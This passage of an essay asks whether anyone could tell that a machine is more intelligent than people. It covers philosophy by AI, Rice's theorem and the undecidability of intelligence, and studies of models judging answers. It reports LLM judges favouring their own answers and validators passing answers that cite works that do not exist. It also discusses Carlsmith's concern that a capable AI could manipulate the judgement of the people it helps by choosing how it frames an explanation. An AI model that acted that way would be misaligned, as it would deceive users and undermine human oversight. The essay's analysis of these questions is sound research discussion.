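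Models can also produce text that states philosophical positions, which may or may not be their own. According to Northeastern University's *What philosophical views do AIs take*, David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University in London, gave several models the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, a survey of professional philosophers' views on major questions. The models' answers can be compared with the philosophers', but it is hard to tell from them whether a model reasoned its way to a view or reproduced one that was common in its training data.

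How people rate the results depends on who they are and what they look for. In a 2023 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model. For each question, experts on Dennett's work tried to pick out his answer from among four by the model. They succeeded 51 per cent of the time, well above the 20 per cent expected from guessing but well below the 80 per cent the researchers had predicted. GPT-3 is now very old, and the experts judged who wrote each answer, not how good the philosophy was.

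In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared the quality of advice from GPT-4o with that of advice from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Members of the American public rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Using raters who weren't ethicists would weaken a test of philosophical skill, but it matters less if ordinary human judgement sets the standard.

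Language models can also act as judges, but they may be biased towards their own answers. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues compared models' choices between pairs of answers with people's choices. GPT-4 preferred its own answers about 10 per cent more often than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25 per cent more often. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers thought their data were too limited to prove a bias. A year later, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models could often recognise their own writing. When further training made a model better at this, its preference for its own writing also grew.

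These studies concern summaries and chat replies, and all of the models are old. But a model that favours its own way of answering may also favour a definition of intelligence that rewards such answers. People have the same weakness, since they have usually defined intelligence by what people are good at. Asking several different models as well as people would reveal some of these biases, but not any that they all shared.

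### Can people leave philosophy to AI?

People may want to hand philosophical questions over to AI, including the question of what intelligence means, and researchers disagree about how safe that would be. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai compared AI's philosophical reasoning with the hands in AI-generated pictures, which at the time often had too many fingers. Dai noted that more people were visibly working on the hands. Anyone can count fingers, so users complained and developers fixed the problem. A bad philosophical argument may look just like a good one, and an AI company has little reason to fix a fault that its customers can't see.

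Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026) is more hopeful, for three reasons. Philosophy needs no laboratory, so AI could do a lot of it quickly. Superintelligent systems could invent ways of producing AI that is better at philosophy. Humans evidently know some things about philosophy, so AI could presumably copy whatever makes that possible.

The first reason is also a reason for doubt. Philosophers don't have to wait for experiments, but they also have no experiments to show that a theory is wrong, so a much faster philosopher could pursue a mistaken theory a long way. The third reason is stronger, at least up to the human level. If people can recognise a good counterexample, an AI that has learned from people should be able to as well. But copying us would not show which of our habits of thought are mistakes.

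Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) offers a view between these two. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself. He describes philosophy partly as extending concepts to cases they were not made for, as when someone asks whether a self-copying pattern in a computer is alive. There may be no objectively correct way to do this, but people can still care that it is done their way, even if they can't say exactly what that way is.

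If that is true of intelligence, we have reason to doubt the premise that reasoning cannot discover what is ours to decide. How people would extend the concept if they had time to think it through is a fact about people. A superintelligent machine could know that fact better than we do, just as a good friend may know what you will choose before you have made up your mind. Carlsmith points out that different people might extend a concept differently even after much reflection. The machine could then tell each group what that group would conclude, but not which group's conclusion should count.

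Carlsmith expects that sufficiently advanced AI will be able to do philosophy as people would want it done, but he worries more about whether it will. This is hard to check because philosophy provides even less feedback than other subjects in which experiments are difficult. Forecasters, for example, can practise on short-term predictions and see how they turn out, which ethicists cannot do. He suggests training AI on good examples of people applying concepts to new cases, and using other AI systems to help people evaluate reasoning they could not have produced themselves.

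He also thinks that many philosophical mistakes do little harm, such as being wrong about whether a hot dog is a sandwich. Most disputes about the word "intelligence" are probably just as harmless. The definition would matter more if governments adopted something like Altman and Brockman's proposal to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, because an AI system would then have a stake in how the word is defined.

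Carlsmith's example of a more dangerous question is where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. A very capable AI might be able to predict that people will give one answer if it explains a situation one way, and the opposite answer if it explains it another way. Both explanations might be accurate. Asking people for their judgement would then no longer let them decide, because the AI's choice of explanation would determine their answer.

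The same could happen if a machine asked people whether it was more intelligent than they are. Their judgement would still be the standard, as the doubt requires, but the machine could control that judgement. Carlsmith would leave some difficult philosophical questions until safe AI systems can help with them. He thinks manipulation is more urgent, since those systems could manipulate the people they help.

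## Could any procedure tell whether a machine is more intelligent than us?

Some computer scientists have argued that even if people agreed on a definition of intelligence, no procedure could reliably apply it to actual machines. Their argument starts from the simpler question of whether a given program will ever stop.

### Will it ever stop?

A program could search for whole numbers that violate Fermat's Last Theorem and stop when it found some. It would run forever, but nobody knew that for certain until Wiles proved the theorem. Running the program could not have shown this, because a program that has run for a century might still stop the next day.

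The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input and always works out correctly whether the program will stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. Suppose someone had written one, called the checker. A programmer could then use it inside another program, Contrary. Contrary receives the text of a program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If the checker answers yes, Contrary loops forever, and if it answers no, Contrary stops.

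When Contrary is given its own text, it runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, so the halting problem is undecidable.

### From stopping to intelligence

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice showed that every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour is also undecidable, a result known as Rice's theorem. "Behaviour" means which answer, if any, the program gives to each input, and a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Properties of the program's text, however, can be easy to decide. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of checking whether a Turing machine's description has at most 100 states.

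*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates the theorem with a very modest property, adding one to any number. Take any program P and any input x, and write a new program that does the following when it receives a number n:

1. Run P on x and ignore the result.
2. Return n + 1.

The new program runs P and then adds one, so it adds one if and only if P stops. A procedure that could recognise every program that adds one could therefore solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

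The same construction works for intelligence if the agreed definition depends only on behaviour. Let Genius be a program that counts as more intelligent than any human, and change the second step to "answer the question as Genius would". The new program is as intelligent as Genius if P stops, and never answers anything if P doesn't. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues concluded from Rice's theorem that we may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived. Using neural networks instead of ordinary code, as modern AI does, doesn't avoid the problem, since *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves the same result for one kind of network.

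A procedure that made mistakes in only one direction would still make absurd ones. If it always reached a verdict and passed every program that behaved exactly like Genius, it would also have to pass at least one program that only added one to a number and at least one that never answered. This follows from a theorem by Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2021) in *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics*.

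### Fox's four traits

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the conclusion about intelligence. Fox assumes that no physical process can compute anything a Turing machine can't, so that every intelligent machine runs a program that some Turing machine could run. A "trait" is then just a set of Turing machines. The paper considers four of them:

- Intelligent machines match people in many or all intellectual activities.
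- Superintelligent machines far surpass every human in all of them, as in Good's definition.
- Contained machines don't leak dangerous information, either in their answers or while computing them.
- Moral machines choose morally responsible actions and compute them in a responsible way.

Fox calls a trait semantic if it depends only on behaviour, so that programs giving the same answers either all have it or all lack it. Fox proves that every non-trivial semantic trait is undecidable, which is Rice's theorem restated for sets of machines. But Fox suspects that none of the four traits is semantic. A program might write a secret into its memory, erase it and give a harmless answer. Another program could give the same answer without ever storing the secret, and only the second would be contained. A self-driving bus that worked out the right manoeuvre only after going over a cliff would not be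 moral.

Fox imagines a ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question. People would think it less intelligent, however good its answers were. Fox therefore conjectures that intelligence is time-bounded: a program is intelligent only if it answers within some limit, which may grow with the length of the question. Fox is more confident of this for superintelligence, which would have to beat people at fast chess, among other things. Any program can be slowed down without changing its answers, so a time-bounded trait can't be semantic, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it.

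This breaks the construction with Genius. P might stop only after a trillion years, and the new program would give brilliant answers far too late to count as intelligent. So whether Rice's theorem applies to intelligence depends partly on whether speed is part of its meaning.

Fox concludes that nobody has shown intelligence to be undecidable, but doesn't conclude that it is decidable. The paper also proves that some non-semantic traits are undecidable. That result applies only if at least one behaviour is enough to give a program the trait, however slowly the program produces it, so it can't apply to a time-bounded trait either.

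### A program with a trap

Including time in the definition doesn't remove the difficulty. Baldan and colleagues show that no procedure can recognise every program that sorts lists of length n in time proportional to n log n, a property that concerns both the program's answers and its speed.

A small change to the construction suggests that many definitions of intelligence would have the same problem. Suppose Genius is fast enough to qualify, and write a program that does this with a question n letters long:

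1. Run P on x for n steps and no longer.
2. If P has stopped by then, answer "banana".
3. Otherwise, answer as Genius would.

This program always answers, and only slightly later than Genius. If P never stops, all the program's answers are brilliant. If P stops after a million steps, the program answers "banana" to every question of a million letters or more. A procedure that could tell whether any given program answers questions of every length well and on time would therefore solve the halting problem.

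Reading the code wouldn't solve this in general. According to *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015), earlier mathematicians proved that if all the programs are certain to answer every input, a procedure that can read their code can decide the same properties of their behaviour as one that can only ask them questions. The procedure that only asks questions must decide after a finite number of them, and a program may behave differently on a question longer than any it was asked.

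A definition that covered only questions of up to 1,000 letters, with an hour to answer each, would be decidable, because an examiner could in principle ask them all. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^1431 such questions.

### Judging particular machines

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it doesn't prevent anyone from judging a particular machine. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a Turing machine with only five states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. When they wrote, nobody knew whether about 40 other five-state machines would ever stop. By 2024 an online group had settled every case, using different arguments for different machines, and checked the whole proof by computer.

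Real computers also have finite memory, and one with m bits and no outside input can be in only 2^m states. After that many steps it has either stopped or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat itself forever. A procedure can therefore decide whether such a machine halts, but one gigabyte of memory allows 2^8,000,000,000 states. Gumbau Mezquita similarly argues that a procedure could in principle decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though it might take impossibly long. He also proves that no procedure can tell in general whether a safety property will survive a system's next change to its own program. Likewise, a verdict on the intelligence of a machine that rewrites itself might apply only to the version tested.

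*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) stresses that such results concern arbitrary systems. It proposes building AI with guarantees from the start instead of trying to prove things about arbitrary programs. This is easier for well-defined abilities. An engineer can write a sorting program together with a proof that it sorts every list, but nobody knows how to do the same for intelligence in general.

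Human judges face the same limit. By the Church–Turing thesis, a person following a fixed procedure can compute only what a Turing machine can. A person relying on intuition could escape this limit only if brains could do something no computer can, which Fox's assumption about physics rules out. Undecidability is therefore no reason to think that people could recognise superior intelligence and machines couldn't.

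It doesn't rule out ordinary testing either. Suppose examiners draw 1,000 tasks at random from a large pool, and a machine does better than a human expert on 600 of them. With the usual 95 per cent confidence, it would do better on between 57 and 63 per cent of the whole pool. The examiners can't extend this result to tasks outside the pool, and they could easily miss a rare fault within it. If one task in 10,000 made the machine give a nonsensical answer, a test of 1,000 tasks would miss the fault about nine times in ten.

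None of these theorems helps to choose the definition, since they apply only once somebody has supplied one.

### Checking and finding

An examiner must also be able to mark the answers, which is a problem if the machine is cleverer than the examiner. But checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying one prime number after another takes 23 divisions, while checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. For a 600-digit number with two prime factors of 300 digits each, trying primes would take far longer than the age of the universe, but a laptop could still do the multiplication almost at once.

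Proofs in Lean have a similar advantage. A program checks each step regardless of how anyone thought of it, so people who could never have proved the local smoothing conjecture can confirm that a machine did. They still have to check that the statement in Lean matches the conjecture, which takes some expertise but far less than proving it.

Contests let judges compare two minds that are both stronger than their own. A beginner who can't follow a game between two chess programs can still see which one gives checkmate.

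Other answers can't be checked this way. Suppose a machine recommends a new pension policy. The results may take forty years to appear, and nobody will see what would have happened under the old policy. People may also disagree about whether the results are good. A new concept can be just as hard to judge. Many European mathematicians distrusted negative numbers for centuries, and we might distrust a machine's best ideas too. Waiting to see what people achieve with a policy or a concept is a slow and unreliable check.

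### Marking answers that nobody knows

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, studied how well AI models can judge answers to questions that the models' examiners can't answer. They selected 500 clear, difficult and popular questions, on subjects from mathematics to science fiction, from about three million unanswered ones on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They then designed "validators", which use language models to look for errors in an answer.

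To measure the validators' accuracy, the researchers took 500 questions with known answers from a very hard test called Humanity's Last Exam and hid the answers from the validators. OpenAI's o3 answered only 20 per cent of the questions correctly, but it judged other models' answers correctly 65 per cent of the time. Nie and colleagues see this as evidence that checking an answer is easier than finding one. The two figures aren't really comparable, however, because a judge that rejects every answer will usually be right when most of the answers are wrong.

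Their most precise validator, which combined two models and passed an answer only if both approved it at every stage, shows the problem. The published percentages imply that 65 of the 500 answers it judged were correct, and that it passed 40, 16 of them correct. Its verdicts were right 85.4 per cent of the time, but rejecting every answer would have been right 87 per cent of the time. It was still useful for deciding which answers people should read first, since 40 per cent of the answers it passed were correct, compared with 13 per cent of all 500.

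Models produced answers that passed a validator for 144 of the unsolved questions. Human experts managed to check the answers to 91 of these questions and accepted answers to 10. Many of the other answers cited works that don't exist, which the validator had not detected.

Weak judges were also bad at ranking. When six judges of different strengths ranked the same five models, four of the models came first at least once, and only the strongest judge reproduced the true order. But with a simple prompt, o3 judged answers better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although Gemini answered more questions correctly. So a judge can be worse at a task than the system it judges and still be useful. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would very probably be better at both answering and judging.

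### Watching a faster society

Hutter suggests that a society of superintelligent machines might look like random noise from outside, which is the extreme case of a weak judge. He expects people to record what the machines do and study it in slow motion for a while, falling further behind. If the society ran 1,000 times faster than ours, people would need 1,000 years to watch one year of its history at a pace they could follow. Eventually the recording equipment would fail to keep up, and observers could measure only rough statistical properties, such as the heat the machines gave off.

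The comparison with noise relies on perfectly compressed information looking random, but information that looks random can still be easy to check. A 300-digit factor of a 600-digit number looks like any other string of digits, yet dividing the larger number by it immediately shows that it is a factor. A randomly chosen 300-digit number would pass that test less than once in 10^299 tries. So even if compression hid what the machines said to one another, we could still see their answers to our questions.

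The machines would have to be willing to answer. Hutter thinks they might slow down to talk to us, but that intelligent conversation would soon become impossible because a human brain can take in only so much. This limits what people could understand more than what they could check. People could keep multiplying larger primes and asking the machines for the factors, but this would measure only the ability to find factors. If two societies of such machines solved every problem that people could set and check, one might still be far more intelligent than the other, but the only difference people could measure would be how quickly they answered.
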